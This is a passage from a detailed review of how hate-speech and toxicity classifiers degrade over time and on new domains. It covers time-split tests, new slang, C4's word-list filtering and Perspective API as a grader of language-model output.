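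The rules may be a bigger problem than the price. X's *Developer Agreement* pages list "Using X data to train ML models (Grok excepted)" among prohibited uses. Grok is the chatbot from Musk's AI company. Read literally, this prohibition covers even a small hate-speech filter. The clause that Roth reported in The Verge is narrower, and forbids using X's content to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". A university that wanted to retrain a filter would need legal advice on which wording applies. Neither wording seems to forbid testing an existing classifier, since that involves no training.

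New test sets are expensive mainly because hateful posts are rare. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of posts were hateful in 2022. At that rate, a random sample would need about 345,000 posts to include 1,000 hateful ones. Retrieving them through the API would cost roughly $1,700. Having three people label each post would take over a million judgements and cost far more. Searching for slurs is cheaper, but it misses hateful posts that don't contain slurs.

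A new test set would lose data over time, as the old ones did, if its creators shared only identifiers. Other platforms have similar rules. Küpfer notes that TikTok tried to make users of its research interface refresh their data at least every 15 days and delete anything that was no longer available.

### Keeping the text, or replacing it

The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the tweets' text. Founta and colleagues put the text and the tweet identifiers in separate files and supplied both on request. Evans and colleagues could therefore use the whole dataset, although 46% of its tweets were no longer on Twitter, and they recommend the method. Separating the text from the identifiers reduces the privacy risk because the text is no longer attached to an account, but the text of deleted tweets still circulates.

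X's *restricted use cases* page allows researchers to give each recipient up to 50,000 full posts a day, provided nobody makes them public. Most abuse datasets would fit within that limit. But Küpfer found that of 50 political science papers that analysed tweets, 60% shared neither text nor identifiers, and nearly a quarter shared the raw text, technically in breach of Twitter's rules.

He also suggests asking users to donate their own data, which is unlikely to work for people who post abuse, and storing posts in public archives. The German National Library has collected German tweets for use within its own systems. He also proposes publishing the text in hashed form, scrambled by a one-way code. If each word had its own code, someone could retrain a filter that only counts words, but the text would be useless to a model built on a pre-trained language network, which needs real words. Hartmann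 and colleagues used identifiers instead of the texts in their archive of Perspective scores, so some of the scored texts may already be unavailable.

Since about 2022, researchers have also tried to replace lost posts with artificial ones. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (2024) cites a set of 274,000 machine-generated entries that covers implicit toxicity about more groups than a hand-written set could. *ToxiCraft* (2024) proposes generated text partly to address dataset decay, though it notes that the evidence is mixed on whether such text can match real, human-labelled examples.

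Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) studied a related task, rewriting toxic sentences politely. They trained models on toxic examples from either people or language models. The models trained on examples from language models always did worse, by up to 30% on a combined measure of quality. The size of the gap may not carry over to classification. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports one likely cause of problems in both tasks, which is that chatbots tend to refuse to write certain kinds of abuse, so generated data contains few examples of them.

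The same survey describes better results when language models label real text. In one project, three models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias, and classifiers trained on those labels matched ones trained on human labels. This saves money on annotation but still requires access to the real text. Artificial posts can add to a training set, but they can't be used to measure how well a 2017 classifier handles what people wrote then or write now.

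## From 2020: tests on later posts, new slang and memes

Anyone with dated, labelled posts can measure how a filter ages without waiting years, by training it on the older posts and testing it on the newer ones. From 2020 several teams did this for abuse and hate speech. Some filters lost a lot of accuracy when the news changed, while others lost almost none over several years. Part of the reported decline comes from hateful posts being rarer in the later test data. Later papers often overstate these results by citing them as proof that accuracy decays with time.

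### How a time-split test works

A low score on later posts doesn't by itself show that a filter is out of date, because those posts may be harder for any filter. A more careful design adds a second model, whose training data include the later period. The two training sets are the same size, and both models face the same test posts. For each month t, the cost of old training data is then

cost(t) = F1 of the newer model in month t − F1 of the older model in month t

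If both models do badly on a month's posts, the posts were probably hard to classify, but if only the older model does badly, its age is the likelier cause.

A simpler design needs only one dataset. Researchers first set aside a random part for testing, then sort the data by date and set aside the newest part instead. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the usual random split overstates the filter's performance, but it can't show whether performance fell gradually or all at once.

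### Steady decline

Justen and colleagues knew of only one previous study that tested abuse filters on posts newer than their training data, an Italian one from 2020. The researchers were working on a service that monitors hate against immigrants, Muslims and Roma on Twitter. They trained two filters on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets, from September 2018 to February 2019. One filter was a support vector machine, a fairly simple model that weighs the words in a text. The other used AlBERTo, a language model pre-trained on Italian tweets.

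Over the six months, F1 for the hateful class fell from 0.54 to 0.26 for the simple model and from 0.56 to 0.33 for AlBERTo. Justen and colleagues write that such a drop would severely damage a filter's usefulness, and Franzese and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of sharp degradation. But the share of tweets labelled hateful also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, and F1 depends heavily on that share. The table gives AlBERTo's results, with false-positive rates calculated from the published figures.

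| AlBERTo filter | Hateful share | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1, hateful class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 54% | 17% | 60% | 0.56 |
| February 2019 | 8.6% | 71% | 24% | 22% | 0.33 |
| September's recall and false-positive rate, February's hateful share | 8.6% | 54% | 17% | 23% | 0.32 |

The last row shows a hypothetical filter with September's error rates and February's share of hateful tweets. Its F1 is 0.32, almost the same as the real filter's 0.33, so the change in the hateful share is enough to explain the whole drop. The same calculation for the simple model gives 0.25, against a measured 0.26. Macro recall, which doesn't depend on the hateful share, rose for AlBERTo from about 0.68 to 0.73.

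This doesn't prove that the filters aged well. The test began at least eight months after the newest training tweets, so it would have missed any earlier decline. The researchers also suspected that their annotators, who worked from older examples, had labeled the 2019 tweets inconsistently. If so, some of the fall in the hateful share came from labeling errors. A moderator would still have noticed the change, since by February nearly four in five flagged tweets were false alarms. But the experiment is poor evidence that new language made the filters worse at telling hateful tweets from acceptable ones.

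*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* avoids this problem. It sorts five datasets by date but keeps the share of abusive posts the same in the training and test sets. The table gives the results for the best fine-tuned model on each dataset.

| Dataset | Time covered | Macro F1, shuffled | Macro F1, sorted by date | Recall on abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, English | 33 months | 0.876 | 0.747 | 84% → 40% |
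| Italian hate speech | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 50% → 31% |
| Spanish hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 55% → 42% |
| Founta and colleagues, English | 10 days | 0.921 | 0.914 | 84% → 77% |
| Chinese sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 64% → 75% |

On four of the five datasets, the filter missed more abuse in the later posts. This may not show in macro F1. On the Spanish tweets, macro F1 barely changed because precision on the abusive class rose by 18 points while recall fell by 13. The filter flagged less, but what it flagged was more often abusive. An operator who wanted to find as much abuse as possible would still have been worse off.

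Recall fell by 6 points on the ten-day dataset, even though general English hardly changes in ten days. A difference of that size on a longer dataset could therefore come from the topics of the week or from chance.

The Chinese dataset is the clearest counterexample to steady decay. It covers eight years, the longest period of the five, and its filter got slightly better at catching sexist posts. The researchers suggest this may be because the Chinese team collected posts by searching for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", so the later posts covered much the same topics as the earlier ones.

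An Italian contest in 2020 also tested filters on tweets from a different period than their training data. Sanguinetti, in *HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020*, reports that the best of the 14 teams' systems reached a macro F1 of 0.809 on those tweets and 0.774 on news headlines. Good systems clearly still worked despite the time gap, but there was no test on tweets from the training period, so it is unknown how much the gap lowered scores, if at all.

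### Sudden drops after events

The worst result in the table, on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, came from attacks on two people whose names had hardly appeared in the training data. Most of the abusive tweets in the late test set were about *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest whose name had been one of the dataset's search terms, and viewers were attacking two of its contestants. The filter missed a tweet that called one of them a horrible person, but caught similar tweets that also contained words such as "her" or "girls". The annotators knew the programme and labelled the attacks as sexist, whereas the filter had no information that the name belonged to a woman.

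Recall on abusive tweets fell from 84% to 40%, the largest loss in any of these experiments. This shows how badly a filter can fail when abuse moves to a new target, but the result comes from one television programme in one dataset, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

The pandemic is a better test of a sudden change because it affected nearly every news topic at once. Justen and colleagues trained one classifier on German newspaper comments up to November 2019 and another on an equally large sample from the whole period up to June 2020. About a third of the second sample came from the months used for testing, but neither training set included the test comments.

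| Month | F1, older training data | F1, training data from whole period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

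Until February, using older training data reduced performance by at most 0.05. In March, as pandemic vocabulary spread through the comments, the reduction jumped to 0.117, and it stayed above 0.08 until the end of the data. There was little sign of a gradual trend before or after the jump.

The older classifier's results alone overstate the damage from ageing. Its F1 fell by 0.18 between November and June, but the other classifier's also fell, by 0.12. Justen and colleagues suggest that the older two-thirds of the second classifier's training data held it back. The share of rejected comments may also have changed from month to month. The second classifier's recall, which appears to be an average over accepted and rejected comments, fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The gap in F1 between the two classifiers grew by about 0.06, and this is the part of the older classifier's loss that can most safely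 be attributed to ageing.

In another experiment, they divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on 5,007 comments from each block and tested it on the other four. The classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers explain this by saying that news builds on older news. A comment from 2020 may mention both the virus and the politicians of 2019, but a comment from 2019 can't mention the virus. If that holds elsewhere, an updated filter should still work on an archive of old comments.

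*ParsHate* (2026), by contrast, reports that models trained on recent Persian posts struggled with earlier ones. Its posts run from 2013 to 2022, and ten years may be long enough for people to stop discussing old topics. The German blocks covered only 20 months.

### Swings from year to year

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, written between 2017 and 2022. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Perspective API. Most were prompted to label each post "respectful" or "toxic", without training on the dataset. For most models, F1 fell on hateful posts over the six years and rose on other posts. The F1 of GPT-4o, the best model overall, went from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts and from 0.737 to 0.742 on the rest.

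Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute the pattern to models relying on old associations between words and missing newer ones. One of their own results points to a simpler cause. A small model called FLAN-T5-small labelled every post as non-hateful in every year. For such a model, recall on the non-hateful class is 1 and precision equals the share s of non-hateful posts, so

F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

A filter that labels every post non-hateful had an F1 on the non-hateful class of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022. Its F1 on that class is 2s/(1 + s), where s is the non-hateful share of the test posts, so s was 50% in 2017 and 71% in 2022. The hateful share therefore fell from about half to 29%. For any filter whose error rates stay the same, that drop lowers F1 on hateful posts and raises it on the others.

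With these shares, each model's recall and false-positive rate can be calculated from its two F1 scores. The paper's example of decline is mT0-large, whose F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. By this calculation, it caught just under half of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 44% of the others in both 2017 and 2022, so it was hardly better than guessing to begin with and did not get worse. GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. Its performance did decline, but by much less than the fall in F1 suggests.

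Perspective API shows the swings most clearly. By the same calculation, it caught about 35% of hateful posts in 2017, 23% in 2018, 43% in 2020 and 34% in 2022. Comparing only 2018 with 2020 would suggest fast improvement, even though the 2022 figure is almost the same as the 2017 one. Some of this variation is probably chance. The published 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, half of them hateful, so the 35% figure could easily be off by 12 points either way.

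The models' ages also make this a weak test of staleness. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, later than every post in the test, so a lack of newer text can't explain any drop in its performance on posts from 2022.

The paper's other comparison, more useful to someone choosing a filter, is between the models' rankings on four well-known, undated hate-speech tests and their ranking on the Reddit posts. The correlations were between −0.15 and −0.28. With only 20 models, all four are compatible with zero, so good scores on undated tests don't necessarily predict bad ones on dated posts, but there was no sign that they predict good ones either.

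### New words, new senses and disguised ones

New posts can contain words that were not in a filter's training data, or familiar words used in a new sense. To test the effect of unfamiliar words, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences from Reddit and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid", without changing the meaning. A filter should give both versions the same label. Perspective API changed its label for 2.9% of the pairs, four open hate-speech filters built on RoBERTa for 3.5% to 6.5%, GPT-4o for 9.4%, and FLAN-T5-large, the worst model, for 16%.

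The kind of coinage made little difference. Averaged over the models, blends such as "doomscrolling" changed 6.5% of labels, wholly new words and phrases 6.4%, and old words with new meanings 5.3%. OpenAI's moderation service never changed its label because it gave every sentence the same one, so a low rate isn't always a good sign.

The replacements keep the sentence's meaning, so the test measures whether an unfamiliar word causes a filter to misclassify the sentence. It doesn't measure whether the filter would detect a newly coined insult, which matters more to a moderator. Testing that would require sentences in which the new word is the only sign of abuse.

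New senses of existing words are harder to handle because the filter has already learned the old sense. "Gammon" meant a kind of ham before it became a British political insult, so a filter trained on recipes and older conversations will have learned to treat it as harmless. Franzese and colleagues sort the 19 words in their lexicon by how the insult arose. Some began as metaphors ("snowflake", "pansy"), others came from names and occupations ("karen", "shill"), and a few were technical descriptions that became slurs ("retarded").

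"Shill" appears 338 times in the project's archive of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and 1,115 times in its modern online posts. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the posts. These raw counts include every sense of a word, so a rising count can't be used to detect that a word has become derogatory. Many of the 19 words are also too old to help with staleness, since "swine" and "scab" were insults long before anyone trained a classifier. "Karen" and "snowflake" are closer to what a filter from 2018 would get wrong. No one has yet published a test of filters on the lexicon, although it was proposed for checking both false alarms on the harmless senses and missed insults.

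Reclaimed slurs change in the opposite direction, and the lexicon contains none. Franzese and colleagues say this is because old newspapers printed few slurs and their modern posts come largely from extremist forums. A filter that learned to treat a slur as abuse will tend to flag the people the slur was aimed at, and more often as reclaimed use spreads.

Respellings and emoji change how an old insult looks without changing its meaning. People usually still understand it at once, but a filter that relies on a word list misses it if the new form isn't listed. In Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia study, character-based models handled misspellings better than word-based ones, and in 2021 Detoxify's developers acknowledged that it had trouble with emoji. Neither observation shows how much accuracy a filter loses as new disguises spread.

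Dog whistles are phrases that sound innocent to most people but carry a hateful meaning for insiders. It is hard to test filters on them because annotators may miss the meaning too, in which case the filter's mistake counts as a correct answer. Tonneau and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they looked at hateful tweets that the best filters had ranked too low to catch. Annotators were more likely to have disagreed about these than about other hateful tweets. Some may have been coded and others merely borderline. Newer training data may not resolve how to classify posts that annotators disagree about.

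Memes add a further difficulty because their meaning may lie in the combination of picture and caption. A harmless photograph of an animal and a harmless sentence about "these people" can make a hateful message together. Detoxify would process only the sentence, and Yahoo's image filter would check the photograph only for pornography. Retraining either on newer examples would not help, since neither receives both halves. A picture can also acquire a new association, which changes the meaning of every caption placed on it even though the wording stays the same. All the time-split results above are for text, so their rates of decline shouldn't be applied to memes. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis misses hate expressed through images, sound and video, and that its share is not trivial.

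### One ordinary day on Twitter

Time-split tests usually draw old and new posts from the same kind of collection, often one gathered with search terms, so a classifier could pass such a test and still do badly on ordinary posts. Tonneau and colleagues checked this with random samples of tweets from 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, and had three people label every tweet. They ran the hate-speech classifiers most downloaded from Hugging Face in August 2024, up to five for each language or country, along with Perspective API and two general language models.

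The filters averaged 9.4% in average precision on these tweets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short artificial sentences written to test particular skills. On the English tweets, the best downloadable classifier scored 9.0% and Perspective 10.1%. These scores are about 25 times better than chance, since only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, but far too low for automatic removal. In an average sample, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful.

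All the tweets come from one day, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to age. The filters did better where the groups that academic datasets concentrate on more closely matched the groups attacked on Twitter that day, with a correlation of 0.76. For two-thirds of the languages and countries, political hate was much more common on Twitter than in the datasets. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. If this holds, another 50,000 examples about the usual targets would help less than a smaller number about whoever is under attack now. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only 12 languages and countries, with as few as 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan sample.

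Nigeria fits the pattern, with a classifier built for Nigerian tweets scoring 30.9% there, against 8.6% for Perspective. Its developers had used partly the same definition of hate as the new labels, which must have helped. Elsewhere, Perspective usually beat the downloadable models, by a wide margin in French (37.7% against 16.0%) and Spanish (34.1% against 11.6%). Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to its design for real-world use, and say its periodic updates may explain why it did better here than in older comparisons. They didn't test older versions, so the effect of the updates is unknown.

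Human moderators using the filters would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets (5.1 million a day for English) to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. Reviewing 1% would have caught 20% to 40% of them in most samples.

### What the remedies gained

Retraining a classifier on recent posts usually raises its score. In the Italian experiment, the researchers retrained AlBERTo each month on all the new tweets labelled since September. In October, the retrained model's macro F1 was 0.005 higher than that of the filter trained on the 2015–2017 tweets, and by February the gap had grown to 0.092. The retraining required about 2,000 newly labelled tweets a month.

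Much of that gain may have come from flagging fewer tweets. In February, the retrained filter caught 54% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others, while the old one caught 71% and wrongly flagged 24%. Their macro recall was almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.73. Raising the old filter's threshold would also have reduced false alarms, and it needs far fewer new labels than retraining. The researchers didn't compare the two methods, but an operator could do so in an afternoon with a few hundred recent posts.

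The German figures give a rough upper limit on the gain from retraining. Adding comments from the test period to the training data raised F1 from 0.590 to 0.632 over the eight months. A newspaper couldn't quite achieve this in practice, because it would need each month's labelled comments before they had been written.

The evidence is mixed on whether to keep old examples, but discarding them seems sensible only when there are plenty of new ones. In the Italian study, AlBERTo did better when trained on accumulated new months than on the latest month alone, but adding the 2015–2017 tweets to the accumulated ones made it worse from November onwards. The old tweets helped the simple model until December and then made it worse. In *ParsHate*, a LLaMA-3 model trained on all ten years reached a macro F1 of 0.790, while models trained on a single year scored between 0.635 and 0.677. They had far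 less data, which probably explains much of the difference. A model trained on a separate Persian dataset from 2020 to early 2023 scored 0.748.

Another idea is to remove words tied to passing events, so that a filter can't depend on them. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* tried this on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, mostly by deleting names and hashtags from the cooking programme. The difference between the shuffled and date-sorted scores shrank from 0.129 to 0.099, but mostly because the filter got worse on the shuffled test. The score on later tweets, which matters more to anyone running the filter, rose only from 0.747 to 0.750.

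Broader training helped more. A version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 English datasets of hate and toxicity scored 0.747 on the later tweets, compared with 0.663 for the ordinary version. OpenAssistant, a general language model that received only an instruction, scored 0.715. It did better on the later tweets than on the shuffled ones, perhaps because more of the later tweets contained swear words.

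Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four open RoBERTa filters built in successive rounds. In each round, people wrote examples meant to fool the current filter, and its developers trained the next version on them. From the first round to the fourth, macro F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.95 on HateCheck. It fell slightly on the dated Reddit posts, from 0.598 to 0.592, and more on the sentences with new words, from 0.645 to 0.574. The filters learned to handle deliberate tricks, but this did not improve their results on the Reddit posts.

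The same study included filters built on TimeLMs, language models that their developers regularly train on recent tweets. These filters changed only 0.3% of their labels when a new word appeared, and their scores varied less from year to year than those of most other models. But their average macro F1 on the Reddit posts was 0.37, lower than nearly every other model's. Training on recent tweets keeps a model's vocabulary current, but people still have to provide the examples of what counts as hateful.

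Classifiers that use an updated lexicon need fewer labelled examples. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* describes an earlier project that listed words whose offensive sense had appeared or disappeared between 2019 and 2020. Giving a classifier that information improved detection even with a small, older training set. Finding the words is the slowest step. Franzese and colleagues used two versions of Gemini 3 to search 522 candidates, running each version ten times. Two runs of the same version agreed on only about 20% of the words, and runs of different versions on about 5%. The researchers kept the 23 words that both versions had found at least once, read examples of each, and removed four.

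## From 2020: use on text and images outside the training data

Using a filter for a new purpose can also expose it to unfamiliar material, which is called domain shift. From about 2020, AI developers ran word lists and comment filters on web pages before training language models on them, and used comment filters to grade what the models wrote. Political scientists applied the same filters to television news and lawmakers' tweets, and people began using nudity filters made for photographs on AI-generated pictures.

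Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how researchers used Perspective API. In 83 papers, researchers tested it as a detector of toxicity or hate speech. In the rest, they relied on it as a measuring tool to grade or probe language models (61 papers), study online discussion (50) or clean training data (29).

### A word list for whole web pages

Language models learn by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. One widely used collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), holds 365 million English pages from an April 2019 copy of the web. Its creators discarded every page that contained an entry from Shutterstock's list of bad words. Shutterstock had used the list to filter search suggestions, which are a few words long. In C4, a false alarm removes an entire page rather than one suggestion.

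Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without this step to see what the list had removed. By their counts, the list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 words, compared with about 430 for the rest, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

The researchers then grouped 100,000 of the pages the list had removed by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of these and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage.

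The losses were much heavier for some dialects. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These figures are a little uncertain, because the software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets and may misjudge web pages. African American English would be rare in C4 even without the list. It makes up 0.07% of the pages, and restoring everything the list removed would raise that only to about 0.11%.

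A mistake in the list lasts longer in a training corpus than in search suggestions. Shutterstock could delete a bad entry and the next suggestion would be correct, but C4 still lacks the pages that the list removed when the creators of C4 applied it. Dodge and colleagues advised against filtering web pages with word lists at all.

Some later corpora check a page's address instead. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list of about 3.7 million sites and addresses to mark adult pages. Fabrice Prigent updates the list two or three times a week for use in school internet filters, so the corpus's developers benefit from upkeep done for another purpose. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combines a list of 4.6 million blocked domains with a score for suspicious words in the address, weighted by severity. Neither method removes a medical page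 because of one word in its text, but both miss abuse on an otherwise respectable site.

### A comment filter for web pages

A classifier can at least score a whole passage. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored the pages of C4 with Perspective API, dropped those above a threshold, and trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. They tested each model by having it continue the beginnings of sentences, 25 times each. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

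| Pages kept | Share of C4 kept | After toxic beginnings | After non-toxic beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Score up to 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Score up to 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Score up to 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

The mildest filter removed 15% of the pages and achieved more than half of the total reduction. The strictest filter made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters still found sentences from the filtered models about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so someone who only read samples could easily have missed the decline.

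Researchers measure prediction errors as loss, which they often convert into perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between:

perplexity = e^loss

With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.9 on the pages that Perspective rated most toxic, multiplying perplexity by about 2.5. This was the intended effect, since a model that predicts abuse badly is less likely to write it. But loss also rose by 0.17 on the least toxic pages, raising perplexity by about 19% on text that nobody wanted to suppress.

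The damage also varied by group. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering worsened its predictions for both, but more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering worsened predictions most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also worsened predictions more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

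Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern without removing any web pages. They used several methods to steer GPT-2, an existing language model, away from toxic text. All the methods learned what was toxic from Civil Comments, the archive of news-site comments behind Jigsaw's second contest. One method multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400, though few people would want to use a model steered that hard.

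Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between groups to the labels. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness, and classifiers also pick up the false link between identity words and toxicity that Jigsaw's second contest was meant to address. They add that the move from news comments to tweets probably caused some of the general increase in perplexity. That move would affect all the tweets to some extent, so it explains the gap less well.

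Web pages are also much longer than comments. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text and that its documentation did not mention this limit. Few comments are much longer than that, but a developer who submitted a whole web page would have received a score for only its opening lines.

### Grading what language models write

The sentence beginnings that Welbl and colleagues used came from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which became a standard test of whether language models produce abuse. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from 100,000 sentences found on web pages. They cut each sentence in half and had a model continue the first half, the prompt, 25 times, for up to about 20 words or word fragments. They scored every continuation with Perspective. The test reports the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts, and the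 share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, that share was 50% on non-toxic prompts.

One full run produces 2.5 million continuations, too many for people to read, so the test needs an automatic grader. Perspective, which Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, had an AUC of 0.97 on comments. To check how well it handled other text, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 passages written by GPT-2.

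| Text | Agreement with the researchers | Correlation with the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Web documents | 88% | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 passages | 80% | 0.65 |

With samples this small, the difference in agreement could be chance. The difference in correlation is harder to attribute to chance, so Perspective probably did worse on a model's writing than on human writing. Neither row covers reader comments, Perspective's original domain, so the total drop in performance outside that domain could be larger.

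The design of the test makes false alarms matter more. If a grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless continuations, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 25 is

1 − (1 − f)^25

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations, it has a 22% chance of flagging at least one of 25 harmless continuations of a prompt. If it wrongly flags 2%, the chance is 40%. Errors on continuations of the same prompt are probably related, which would lower these figures. Even so, a model that never wrote anything abusive could get a worrying result from a classifier that was right 98% of the time.

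Gehman and colleagues read the scores as probabilities, because Jigsaw had calibrated them. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did this against a set of comments of which half were toxic. If a score s is correct for such a set, and toxic texts make up a share h of the texts someone actually wants to grade, then Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text with that score is toxic:

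probability = s × h / (s × h + (1 − s) × (1 − h))

Suppose 1% of a model's continuations are toxic. A continuation that scores 0.5 then has a 1% probability of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has only an 8% probability. These figures are rough because they assume that toxic and harmless texts each get the same spread of scores as before, but the problem gets worse as models produce less toxic text.

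Welbl and colleagues had people rate about 300 continuations from each of their models, including extra ones with high Perspective scores so that there would be enough to study. For the most strongly filtered models, most continuations that Perspective rated very likely toxic were false alarms. Among all the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Cutting continuations off at a fixed length also caused some errors, because the first few letters of an innocent word can look like a swear word.

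Perspective's scores also suggested that the strictly filtered model was more abusive in reply to Black speakers, but human ratings did not. When the prompts were tweets in African American English, the model produced at least one flagged continuation 22% of the time, compared with 14% for white-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

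Welbl and colleagues found that lower Perspective scores generally went with lower human ratings across their models, so the scores could still be used to identify which methods worked. But they doubted that lowering the already low scores further would reduce actual abuse.

Gehman and colleagues also put Shutterstock's word list to a third use, preventing GPT-2 from writing any word on it. The share of non-toxic prompts with at least one continuation flagged by Perspective fell only from 48% to 43%. Most of the flagged text evidently didn't need a listed word to be flagged, whether it was abusive or a false alarm.

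### The default in "evaluate"

Hugging Face's free software library "evaluate" contains ready-made measurements for language models. Its toxicity measurement defaults to a classifier made to detect hate speech. The classifier's definition of hate, given in Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, is narrower than toxicity because it requires abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as religion or gender.

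The card's own example shows how confusing this can be. The sentence "he is a douchebag" scores 0.8564, which is sensible for toxicity, but the insult has nothing to do with any group, so it isn't hate by the definition on the same page. The classifier may score it highly because it learned a mixture of hate and toxicity. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) started from 468,928 entries in 11 older datasets, some labelled for hate and others for toxicity. The definition doesn't tell a developer which insults the classifier will catch.

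The researchers then retrained it over four rounds on 41,255 sentences, 54% of them hateful, that 20 trained annotators had written to fool it. The default classifier in "evaluate" comes from the fourth round. It was therefore trained partly on old social media posts and partly on invented sentences designed to be difficult, but it is now used on text written by language models. The default threshold of 0.5 comes from RealToxicityPrompts, which applied it to Perspective's scores, and a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing from a different classifier.

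This kind of classifier is likely to do worse on data unlike its training data. In Di Bonaventura and colleagues' tests, the fourth-round filter did far worse on Reddit posts than on artificial sentences. Vidgen and colleagues cite several studies in which filters trained on Twitter missed hate on Gab, another social network. They also note that the best F1 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets rose from 0.74 in 2016 to 0.93 in 2018, so scores within one dataset were high even though some filters failed elsewhere.

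Even a change of writer can lower a classifier's performance. In Vidgen and colleagues' second round, the classifier did well when the same annotators had written both the training and test sentences. Although all the annotators followed the same instructions, its performance dropped substantially on sentences by those whose work was not in the training data. For the later test sets, the researchers took about half of the entries from such annotators.

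### Measuring political incivility

Political scientists used comment filters to study whether public debate was getting ruder, because the filters could score far more material than research assistants could read. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, scored all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and reported a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. They describe their classifier, Perspective, as validated. Hartmann and colleagues object that Frimer's team treated Perspective's toxicity score as a measure of incivility without discussing the difference between the two.

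Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested that substitution on congressional tweets that people had coded for incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. At that score, if Perspective caught half of the uncivil tweets, about three in four of the tweets it flagged would be civil.

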